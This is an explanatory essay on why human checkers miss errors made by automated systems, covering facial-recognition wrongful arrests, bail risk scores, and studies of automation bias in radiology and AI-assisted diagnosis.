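In July 2025 US Marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, at gunpoint while she was babysitting four children, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). Police in Fargo, North Dakota, wanted her for bank fraud. She says she had never been there. Ratanpal (2026) reported for MPR News that police in neighbouring West Fargo, investigating a similar case, had run the suspects' fake IDs through face-recognition software. The software identified her as a "potential suspect with similar features", and West Fargo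 police passed her name to Fargo police. She became a suspect there after a Fargo detective compared the bank's surveillance video with her driving licence photo and social media accounts, according to Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026).

At this step, the detective should have looked for another kind of evidence. The software had picked Lipps because she resembled the suspect, so the detective added very little by confirming the resemblance. Suppose one person in 100,000 looks enough like a suspect to convince a detective. A database of 10 million people would contain about 100 such people, at most one of whom committed the crime. All 100 would still look like the suspect in a second comparison of the photographs, but checking where they were that day would rule out nearly all of them.

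Lipps's bank records placed her in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles away, at the time of the frauds. Particle.news' *Fargo Facial Recognition Misidentification Jailed Tennessee Woman for Nearly Six Months* reports that she spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before going to North Dakota, and that the first substantive interview took place on 19 December. Prosecutors dropped the charges five days later. Fargo's police chief has since said the department made mistakes, including wrongly assuming that West Fargo's report came with supporting evidence. In September 2026 Lipps sued the city and the detective for $10 million.

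In *More than a dozen wrongful arrests due to police reliance*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Yu and Wessler counted 14 publicly known US cases, including hers, by about April 2026. In many of them, police had evidence against the match or could easily have found some.

| Person arrested | Police force | Evidence against the match |
|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks (2019) | Woodbridge, New Jersey | DNA and fingerprint tests that police did not wait for |
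| Michael Oliver (2019) | Detroit | Tattoos covering both arms |
| Kimberlee Williams (2021) | Three Maryland counties | Social media posts placing her in Oklahoma |
| Porcha Woodruff (2023) | Detroit | She was eight months pregnant |
| Trevis Williams (2025) | New York City | He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect |

A detective who treated the match as possibly false could make all of these checks without knowing how the software works.

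A witness may not catch a false face match. In at least seven of the cases, police put the matched person's photograph in a line-up and a witness picked it. If the software has found the closest lookalike among millions of faces and the other photographs show people who look less like the culprit, even an honest witness is likely to choose the lookalike. Two witnesses chose Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida arrested in 2024 after a 93% match, according to Biometric Update's *Florida man's facial recognition match not probable cause for wrongful arrest*. The 93% measures how alike two pictures are, which is different from the probability that the police have the right man. Detroit no longer lets its officers seek a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up, and Indiana has passed a similar law.

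The judge who signs a warrant could also catch the error, but sees only what the police choose to include. Yu and Wessler say the police who sought Kimberlee Williams did not tell the court about the face match. She spent six months in jail. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky, S. Chad Meredith, allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit to proceed against the detective who had him arrested over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reported that Meredith ruled the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also saw good reason to think that no court would have issued the warrant if the detective had explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing.

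Osorio is not among the 14, so the known total is at least 15. The true number is probably higher, since people who plead guilty or never learn about the match would not be counted. Nobody knows how many correct arrests began with a match, so the count can't give an error rate. Mistaken eyewitnesses also put innocent people in prison long before this software existed, and contributed to about two-thirds of the American convictions that DNA evidence later overturned.

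### Risk scores and bail

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the person can go home until the trial. In Dane County, Wisconsin, the main choice is between a signature bond, which is a promise to pay if the person doesn't come back to court, and cash bail, which must be paid before release. Many courts give the judge a risk score to help with this decision.

Dane County tested the Public Safety Assessment. It gives two six-point scores, one for the risk that the person will miss a court date and one for the risk of a new crime, and a yes-or-no flag for violent crime. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) lists nine factors that determine the scores. These factors are mainly prior convictions and missed court dates, along with age, and do not include race or gender. A further set of rules turns the scores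 into a recommendation, which the judge can ignore.

A score like this can't be wrong about one person in the way a face match can. If it implies a 20% chance of a new crime and the person commits none, the score may still be accurate, because it implies that four out of five such people won't commit one. Researchers need many cases to learn whether the score helps judges.

Imai and colleagues ran a randomised trial over 30 months between 2017 and 2019. A court employee numbered the cases in order of arrival, and the judge received the score only for even-numbered cases. Early results from nearly 1,900 cases showed little overall effect on the judges' decisions or on what the arrested people did afterwards. They suggested, but did not establish, that the score made judges more lenient with women and stricter with men rated as risky.

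To tell whether the decisions were better, the researchers also had to count unnecessary cash bail. If a judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, nothing that happens later reveals the mistake. Randomisation makes the count possible because the two groups should contain the same number of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. Suppose each group has 1,000 cases. Judges without the score release 50 people who go on to offend, and judges with it release 40. The judges with the score must therefore have set cash bail for ten more of the would-be offenders. If they set cash bail 30 more times in total, the other 20 were unnecessary.

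*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), a later analysis by the same team, used this reasoning and found that the score did not make judges' decisions more accurate. It also found that following the score alone would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge. The score probably didn't help judges because they already had the information behind it, and more. It also tended to be harsher than they were, which likely explains why following it alone would have been worse. In 20.7% of the cases decided without the score, the judge chose a signature bond where the score would have recommended cash bail. Judges who saw the score still departed from it, usually to be more lenient. Someone who thinks a new crime is many times worse than a needless stay in jail could reasonably rank the score above the judges.

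Evidence from one county isn't conclusive, and a trial's design may affect its result. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used the Dane County data to simulate judges with various biases, and the score's measured effect changed with those biases and with how the experiment assigned cases.

Evidence from elsewhere is less favorable to judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied bail judges in a large American city who could override an algorithm's score. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most of their overrides were no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The study compared each judge with an algorithm that released the same share of people, so the algorithm wasn't penalized for harshness, as it was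 in Dane County. The result suggests that only a few judges improve decisions by overriding the algorithm, and a court that doesn't measure overrides can't tell which judges those are.

Judges also disagree with one another. In a 1974 study for the Federal Judicial Center, 50 federal judges proposed sentences for the same set of case files. For one extortion case, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to twenty years and a $65,000 fine. Sentencing differs from setting bail, and American sentencing rules have changed since then, but two people with identical records, who would get the same score, can still get different decisions from different judges.

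That is a good argument for scores only if they are also accurate, since MiDAS treated identical records alike too. A published formula at least lets outsiders look for its errors and propose a better one. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) used the Dane County data to search for new scoring rules that might lead to better outcomes while staying as simple and open as the existing ones.

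## Why do qualified people miss errors they were asked to catch?

Most of the people who missed the errors in the previous sections were qualified to catch them. Sullivan & Cromwell's reviewers could read the Bankruptcy Code, and the Fargo detective could have checked where Angela Lipps was on the day of the fraud. A checker can miss an error for several reasons, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another. Organisations often respond to such failures by telling people to be more careful, which may not address the reason the error was missed.

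| Why the checker misses the error | Example | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias: accepting a wrong suggestion, or overlooking what the machine didn't flag | A radiologist changes a correct reading to agree with the program | Have the checker form a view before seeing the suggestion |
| Automation complacency: watching less because the system usually works | Uber's operator in Tempe looks at her phone | Cut competing tasks, and plant errors to find |
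| Lost situation awareness: not having followed events when the system fails | A driver looks up and has to work out what is happening | Keep the checker doing part of the task, or allow time to catch up |
| Lack of skill | A student would have missed the fracture without the program too | Teach the student, or assign someone else |

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Both problems affect experts as well as beginners, and they overlap because both depend on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention, and simple practice doesn't cure it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions don't prevent it.

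In a 1995 study of the loss of situation awareness, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris gave people a navigation task with help from an expert system, a program that advises in place of a specialist, and then made the system fail. People with a poorer grasp of the situation took longer to decide what to do, most likely because they had stopped working things out for themselves and were passively receiving answers. How much control people kept made a large difference. According to slides published by NASA, the more a system automates, the more it helps when it works and the more trouble it causes when it fails. The proposed remedy is to make the system's workings more visible to the operator, which might reduce the trouble without giving up the help.

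An organisation has to measure how well checkers do without the tool if it wants to separate a lack of skill from the other causes. If a doctor finds a tumour when working alone but misses it after a program has marked the scan as clear, more training on tumours probably won't help.

### What a wrong suggestion does to a trained doctor

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the output critically. Alongside ordinary references, they could choose to consult advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.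 The other 22 had the same model's advice without planted errors.

For each case, the physicians gave up to three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against them, then a leading diagnosis and up to three next steps. The scoring plan in AEA RCT Registry's *Trust or Verify?* (2025) gave one point for a plausible diagnosis and two for a fully correct answer to any other part. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which advice each participant had been offered.

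| | Clean advice | Flawed advice | Simple gap | Adjusted gap (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The simple gap is the difference between the two groups' averages. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what that difference would have been if the groups had been alike in other respects. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance could easily have put more of the stronger ones in the group with flawed advice, where their ability would have hidden some of the harm. That could explain why the adjusted gap is larger, though the trial's abstract doesn't list what the model adjusted for. Either gap supports much the same conclusion, because the simple gap of 11.6 is well within the range around the adjusted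 gap of 14.

Both figures understate the effect of a wrong answer because they average over six cases, only three of which contained planted errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the flawed advice lowered scores by 23 to 28 points on each case where it appeared.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice, or how many of the physicians would have got those cases wrong anyway. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that a large problem remained after 20 hours of training but not whether the training reduced it. The sample was small, GPT-4o is now far behind the best models, and a written case leaves out the patient, who might say something that contradicts the advice. Real errors may also be easier or harder to notice than planted ones.

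### Comparisons with unaided work

Several studies of medical images fill part of that gap. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* had nine readers look for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers correctly gave the "unremarkable" rating in 19 of 30 readings when working alone, but in only 7 with the AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. The inexperienced readers had done as well as the most experienced ones when working alone, so their problem on these scans was deference to the AI rather than a lack of skill. However, each figure is based on only 30 readings.

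The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience gave less protection. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had chosen the suggestions themselves, making the first ten correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
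|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Correct suggestions may have improved the radiologists' results in the first column, so the drop does not measure how much worse they did than they would have done alone. Still, it is hard to believe that a very experienced radiologist working alone would get more than half of those 12 mammograms wrong.

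Having people decide before they see the AI's suggestion doesn't fully solve the problem. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations, then saw the AI's opinion and could change their answers. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. Correct feedback raised it by about 13 points both overall and among students. On these figures, the AI would reduce the whole group's average accuracy only if it was wrong in nearly three-quarters of cases. That is a strong argument for keeping the tool, provided the errors it introduces are no more dangerous than those it removes.

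A checker can also recognise the right answer but not act on it. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested residents (doctors training as specialists) on breast images. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong, residents who had put the image in the correct category still changed the patient's management to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. Residents chose the wrong category but the right management in 4.3%. Perhaps the residents trusted themselves to describe an image but not to decide the patient's care.

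Evidence from working clinics is scarcer and less alarming. The randomised trial *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians whose patients had used a chatbot beforehand with those of physicians whose patients had not. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, and the researchers found no significant difference in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The physicians apparently didn't just copy what the chatbot had written, but they may have ignored it, and the comparison didn't test whether they would notice a wrong assessment.

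### Why rare errors are harder to spot

The experiments with planted errors may overstate how well people catch errors, because the planted ones were so common. Half the cases in one arm of Qazi's trial were flawed. A good commercial system may be wrong once in a hundred or a thousand cases, and people are more likely to miss rare things, even when looking for them.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) compared how often breast-imaging specialists at an American hospital missed cancers when cancer was rare and when it made up half the cases. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 50 mammograms with visible cancers and 50 normal ones into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists, keeping cancer at about 1% of cases. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory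 session of about three hours, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six radiologists, and each of the other eight was found by at least one.

False alarms, by contrast, fell from 27% in the laboratory to 20% in the clinic, though that difference could be chance. This suggests that people want stronger evidence before they report something rare, and they may also stop searching sooner. Wanting stronger evidence is often sensible. Suppose a faint shape is ten times as likely to appear on a scan with cancer as on one without. If half of all scans show cancer, a scan with the shape has a 91% chance of showing it. If only 1% do, the chance is 9%. But by the threshold rule, a 9% chance still justifies another test if missing a cancer is more than about ten times as bad as an unnecessary test. Checkers instinctively adjust for how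 rare an error is, but they may not adjust for how much harm missing it would do.

The clinic and the laboratory differed in more than the number of cancers, so rarity may not explain the whole gap. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, which would have narrowed the gap. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* found a similar pattern in millions of searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game about finding banned items in luggage. Players were very poor at spotting the rarest items.

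The invented example in the first section assumed that a good checker catches 80% of errors however rare they are, which is probably too generous. With the more accurate machine, review was worthwhile only if the checker caught more than 60% of errors. A fall in detection like the one in the mammography study, from 88% to 70%, would use up much of the margin between 80% and 60%.

Adding reviewers may not help. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) points out that people who see the same stream of mostly normal cases develop the same reluctance to flag anything, so their misses coincide and a majority vote won't cancel them. Planting errors is more promising because it makes them less rare. In laboratory experiments, researchers have changed the effect by showing people a burst of images with many targets before the real search. The radiologists in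 the clinic never recognised the inserted mammograms, which suggests that a hospital could plant cases without disrupting the work, as long as it keeps them out of patients' medical records.

### When accepting is the quickest thing to do

Complacency can set in after very little success. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly failed the automatic checks, and sometimes passed them despite containing a defect. Participants often missed these hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Of the 24 people who encountered a hidden defect straight after a visible failure, 12 fixed it, compared with 1 of the 11 who encountered one after a single correct task. The groups are small, but the wide gap fits what one person told the researchers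 in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

Participants who found the defects also tended to spend longer on the task. They may have spent some of that time fixing what they found, but a check that could reveal a hidden defect also takes longer than glancing at a row of passed tests. Many of those who missed the defects had run generic checks that couldn't have exposed the problem, or had seen evidence of it and misread it. Anyone relying on a log that records only whether someone opened the file and clicked "approve" would judge them all diligent.

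Workload and pay can make it rational to check quickly. A radiologist paid $20 per scan, for example, would earn $600 an hour by accepting the program's result in two minutes, but $200 an hour by taking six minutes to form an independent view. The ClinicalTrials.Veeva registration for Qazi's trial, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, lists time pressure, financial incentives and fatigue among the factors that worsen automation bias. However, the trial didn't measure any of them, and none of the experiments above varied how participants were paid. Patent examiners granted weaker patents when they had fewer hours, which is a reason to take workload seriously. Payment per case plausibly has an effect too, but its size in AI review is unknown.

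Screen design also affects whether people catch errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that its user stops reading the requests. The information needed to make a decision may be spread over pages of plans and tool records, while the button to continue is always in the same place. This position paper argues for its account more than it tests it. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) ran an experiment on simpler software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. People more often misidentified a mass when it lay outside the marked area, so a mark that helps a reader find one problem can draw attention away from another.

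### Warnings, training and mandatory sign-off

A general warning seems to do little. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong advice on chest X-rays even after being told that the system was unreliable. Such a warning gives them no way to know which answer to doubt. Warnings about particular answers have better support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a 2026 trial with 72 physicians in which case-specific signals, combined with a note on the model's general accuracy, raised scores by 7.6 points.

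Showing the model's reasoning has had mixed results. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that ordinary answers and lists of possible diagnoses brought no clear improvement over working without AI, but physicians who saw the reasoning behind a diagnosis were better at correcting the model's mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that showing the reasoning did not reduce the influence of biased answers. An older study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, found that clinicians were right 61.7% of the time with a biased model and 63.9% when it also gave explanations, not a significant gain. Reasoning probably helps readers who know enough to find the faulty step, but it may make a wrong answer more convincing to anyone else.

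There is only weak evidence that teaching people how AI fails helps them catch its errors. Parasuraman and Manzey found that such training didn't prevent automation bias, and the physicians in Qazi's study were still vulnerable to it after 20 hours of training. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), second-year medical students heard a lecture on AI's limitations before working through cases with a chatbot, but they did not reliably tell when it was helping them and when it was misleading them. Experience in the underlying work did make a difference, though. Very experienced readers resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners in both imaging studies, but employers can't provide that experience quickly.

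Mandatory sign-off has the least support as a way of catching errors. The radiologists in the mammography study had to report on every scan and still missed 30% of the inserted cancers, and Michigan's fraud findings were wrong 44% of the time even with some human involvement. Gaube and colleagues say that an overseer needs both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. Without those, a signature creates an illusion of control and makes someone responsible for harm they could not have prevented. Sign-off might work better if checkers had to supply something they could get only by doing the check, such as the sentence in a court decision that supports a claim in the brief.

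## What must a checker know to recognise a wrong answer?

To supply the sentence that supports a legal claim, a checker needs to know what would count as support, and a doctor can't challenge a diagnosis without some idea of what else might be wrong with the patient. The knowledge needed to recognise a wrong answer has several parts, and a checker may have only some of them.

| What the checker needs to know | Driving | Medicine | Law and official decisions |
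|---|---|---|---|
| What a normal case looks like | How early a car usually slows for stopped traffic | How much healthy breast tissue varies between women | What an ordinary benefit claim looks like |
| Which facts must be present | Whether a school bus has its stop arm out | Whether a patient with a sore groin has been moving around | Whether anything besides a face match links the suspect to the crime |
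| How often each explanation is true | How often an object in the lane is an empty bag | How common each possible disease is in such patients | How many people in a database resemble the suspect |
| What the source actually says | The camera image, not the car's label for it | The scan, not the program's report on it | The court decision, not the brief's summary |
| Local conditions | When nearby schools let children out | Which patients and scanners the hospital has | Which courts' decisions bind this judge |

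Knowledge of what is normal can be hard to put into words. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009) describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses couldn't explain how, but researchers identified the signs they were using by asking them about particular babies. Some of the signs had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of those in adults, so someone who knew only adult patients would have misread them. The signs later became the basis of a teaching programme for new nurses.

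A checker needs to know how common each possibility is, because an answer can fit all the facts and still be wrong. Suppose a program suggests a rare disease that produces a patient's symptoms in 90% of the people who have it, while a common disease produces them in only 10%. If the common disease is 100 times as common, it is still about 11 times as likely to be the cause, even if every sentence in the program's explanation is true. Experienced people make this mistake too. Kahneman and Klein cite Paul Meehl's 1954 review of about 20 studies, in which simple statistical formulas nearly always predicted better than clinicians. Meehl attributed this partly to clinicians ignoring how common each outcome was.

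To spot an omission, a checker needs a list of what should be there. If every case requires the same fact, such as the allergies in a discharge note, somebody else can write the list in advance. But if the need for a test depends on the patient, the checker has to work out their own plan and compare it with the AI's.

Even experts may not fully use what they know when a machine is helping. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, had ten readers from Britain's breast-screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial program. The median share of cancers that readers found, among those the program had failed to mark, fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that their gaze paused slightly fewer times per second on those cases. The readers had found most of these cancers on their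 own six weeks earlier, so they had the necessary knowledge. The researchers deliberately included many of the program's errors, so a drop of this size would affect far fewer patients in a clinic.

### When is a sense that something is wrong worth trusting?

Experienced checkers often suspect an error before they can say what it is. Kahneman spent much of his career showing how such intuitions fail, while Klein studied firefighters and others whose intuitions succeed. They expected to disagree about when to trust intuition, but they agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had an adequate chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Confidence is a poor guide, because people can feel just as sure of an intuition without any skill behind it. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*,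 describe a consensus since the 1990s that this kind of expertise develops only under particular conditions.

Steering and braking meet the conditions, because roads are fairly regular and a driver who steers badly sees the result at once. Feedback about serious danger is much rarer. At the human rate in Waymo's comparison, a driver is in a crash that injures someone about once every 265,000 miles, or every 20 years at 13,000 miles a year. A driver who glances at a phone nearly always does so without harm. Someone supervising a self-driving car may learn from thousands of uneventful miles that there is no need to watch. A remote agent who answers a car's question may never find out whether the answer was right unless the company tells them.

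Radiology scans contain reliable cues, but radiologists learn about false alarms sooner than missed cancers. If a radiologist calls back a woman who doesn't have cancer, further tests will usually show this within weeks. A missed cancer may take years to appear, and the radiologist may never hear of it if another hospital finds it. Taib and colleagues used tissue tests or three years of follow-up to establish the right answers for their cases.

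Kahneman and Klein consider medicine fairly regular, but they cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that found that doctors and nurses showed real expertise in some tasks and performed poorly in others. Feedback on a diagnosis is often unclear, since a patient who recovers may have had something else and one who gets worse may go to another doctor. Feedback can even reinforce a mistake. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician known for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He felt each patient's tongue without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease.

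Shanteau's review listed court judges among the professions that performed poorly, though judges do several different jobs. A judge who misreads a decision may hear about it from the lawyers within weeks, as Judge Neals did, or from an appeals court much later. A bail judge can learn that someone they released has committed a crime, but not that someone they jailed would have stayed out of trouble. That feedback seems likely to make bail judges too strict. Yet the judges in Dane County were more lenient than the risk score and generally did better than the score would have done alone, so poor feedback doesn't prove that a particular group of judges is bad at the job. Kahneman and Klein were also writing about quick intuition, whereas a judge with three weeks and a library can reason through a question.

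### How much does experience protect a checker?

The best evidence comes from breast imaging, where researchers can show the same cases to people with different amounts of experience. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), described earlier, tested radiologists with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about a fifth of the time. Even the very experienced ones, who averaged more than 15 years in the job according to Inside Precision Medicine, were right less than half the time. Inexperienced radiologists were also more likely than the others to follow a suggestion that overstated the danger, which in a clinic could mean unnecessary biopsies.

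Newer studies broadly agree, although they are small. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues gave six breast radiologists 200 mammograms and secretly made some of the AI's ratings wrong. They altered 30% of the ratings by one category, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, which is a much subtler error than a wildly wrong diagnosis. Readers who saw the AI's rating first followed a wrong one in 36.1% of cases. When they gave their own rating first, they still changed a correct answer to match the AI's wrong one in 33.9%. Among those who saw the AI's rating first, the least experienced followed a wrong one in 41.7% of cases and the most experienced in 30.0%, but each group had only two readers. Errors roughly halved when readers saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, but this was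 their third round with the same images, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

Experience gave much better protection in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, which compared ten senior residents with ten junior ones. The senior residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, chose the right management in 90.7% of cases when the AI's estimate was right and 89.3% when it was wrong. The junior residents' rate fell from 77.3% to 45.3%. When the AI correctly indicated cancer, the juniors chose the right management 92% of the time but put the case in the right diagnostic category only 44% of the time, so many of them were probably taking the answer from the AI's estimate.

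The senior residents may have done so well because the cases were written descriptions that already named the abnormalities, and because the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. They only had to know what the findings meant, whereas someone reading a mammogram also has to find them. Gaube and colleagues list three separate requirements for an overseer, who must have access to the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. Experience with the underlying work seems to help a great deal with interpretation, but it can't help with a suspicious area that the checker never looks at.

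Checkers also reject good advice. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* reported that radiologists in a Swedish screening trial with nearly 55,000 women tended to agree too often with the software's false alarms and too seldom with its correct flags. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, doctors looking for disease in the gullet disregarded correct suggestions and reached a wrong diagnosis in 16% of cases. Telling checkers to be more suspicious could therefore make them less accurate, since AI support can also improve overall accuracy, as it did for the radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025).

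### Does a checker have to be able to do the task?

Many people believe that nobody can check work they couldn't do themselves. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To recognise an answer as wrong, a checker has to compare it with the right answer or with a condition that every right answer must meet.
2. In skilled work, the checker has no such condition to use without first working out the right answer.
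3. Working out the right answer is the same as doing the task.
4. Therefore, the checker must be able to do the task.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and the third is close to a definition. The second is true of some questions and false of others. Kahneman and Klein mention a puzzle that asks for a word that goes with *dive*, *light* and *rocket*. Few people find the answer quickly, but almost anyone can see that *sky* works and that *house* doesn't, because it goes only with *light*. People can therefore use the three words to check an answer even if they couldn't have solved the puzzle.

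| | Easier to check than to do | About as hard to check as to do |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | Is the stop arm out? | Is it safe to change lanes now? |
| Medicine | Does the record list an allergy to this drug? | Is this the right diagnosis? |
| Law | Does this case exist? | Does the brief leave out a better case? |

A diagnosis is hard to check because several diseases may fit the symptoms, so the doctor has to compare the AI's suggestion with alternatives it may not have mentioned. Checking is much easier if a blood test or biopsy can settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that the difficulty of checking could explain why AI has helped doctors more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a marked spot on a scan, but checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a randomised trial that the review describes, 50 physicians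 scored 76% on written cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who could recognise its better answers on sight should have scored much closer to 92%. But the trial didn't test this explanation, and some physicians may have asked the model poor questions and never seen its best answers.

Even where the conclusion holds, the checker doesn't have to be as good as the machine. Suppose a machine is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases, a doctor working alone would be wrong in 200, and their errors are unrelated. The doctor would be right in 40 of the 50 cases that the machine got wrong, but wrong in 190 that it got right. If the doctor's answer always prevailed, the number of errors would rise from 50 to 200. If the doctor instead ordered a definitive test after every disagreement, this would catch at least 40 of the machine's errors but require at least 230 tests.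 A checker who is not accurate enough to overrule the machine can therefore still identify cases that need another look. This works only if the doctor forms an answer independently, which the mammography studies suggest is difficult with the machine's answer in view.

### What can non-specialists catch?

Supporters of procedures and checklists point out that an expert can do part of the checking in advance by deciding which questions to ask. Someone with no legal training can then look up a case. A clerk with weekly payroll records could have seen that a claimant in Michigan worked in January and claimed benefits in March. A police supervisor could refuse to seek a warrant until a detective had found out where the suspect was on the day of the crime. These checkers need access to the right records and the authority to stop the process, but they don't need to know how to write a brief or investigate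 a fraud. Gaube and colleagues similarly recommend clear standards for what counts as a problem.

The evidence on surgical checklists is mixed. In 2009 Alex Haynes, Atul Gawande and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals adopted a 19-item checklist. David Urbach and colleagues found no significant fall in deaths when hospitals across Ontario, Canada, introduced surgical checklists. Surgical teams are specialists, so even the better result shows only that a checklist can help people who already know the work.

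People also skip easy checks. In a puzzle that Kahneman and Klein describe, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents for the ball, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. About half of students at universities such as MIT and Princeton get this wrong, as do about 90% at somewhat less selective ones, though they all know how to do the addition. Writing the check into a procedure helps if it makes people work out the answer. It didn't help in Austin, where the remote agent received the right question from the car about the school bus but answered it incorrectly.

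A checklist is weakest against errors that its author didn't foresee. Kahneman and Klein regard noticing that a case fits no familiar pattern as a sign of real expertise, and a fixed list of questions can't replace that skill. A checklist might cover common omissions, such as the counselling and follow-up that medical AI often leaves out, but it would still take somebody who knows medicine to notice that an unusual patient needs a test the answer doesn't mention. Organisations could therefore give the look-ups to non-specialists or software and save their experts' time for interpretation and omissions, provided nobody mistakes a completed checklist for a full review.

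### What does knowledge of the tool add?

Knowing how a tool tends to fail helps a checker decide where to look. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, 20 of them wrong, and a checker has time to examine 100. A random sample will contain two errors on average. If the checker knows that one type of output makes up a tenth of the total but contains half the errors, examining those 100 instead will cover ten errors. In a legal brief, for example, a checker might start with the citations for the weakest argument, where language models are more likely to invent cases.

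Knowing the tool can also keep people from relying on misleading signs. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites 2024 research in which language models mostly stated 80–100% confidence whether or not they were right. Newer models may be better, but a confident tone is still weak evidence. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, warns that a score of 87 from an imaging program doesn't mean an 87% chance of cancer. He wants radiologists to write one line whenever they and the program disagree, so that after a year their department knows where the program fails on the department's own patients. Someone still has to find out which was right in each case, and the record won't include errors they both made.

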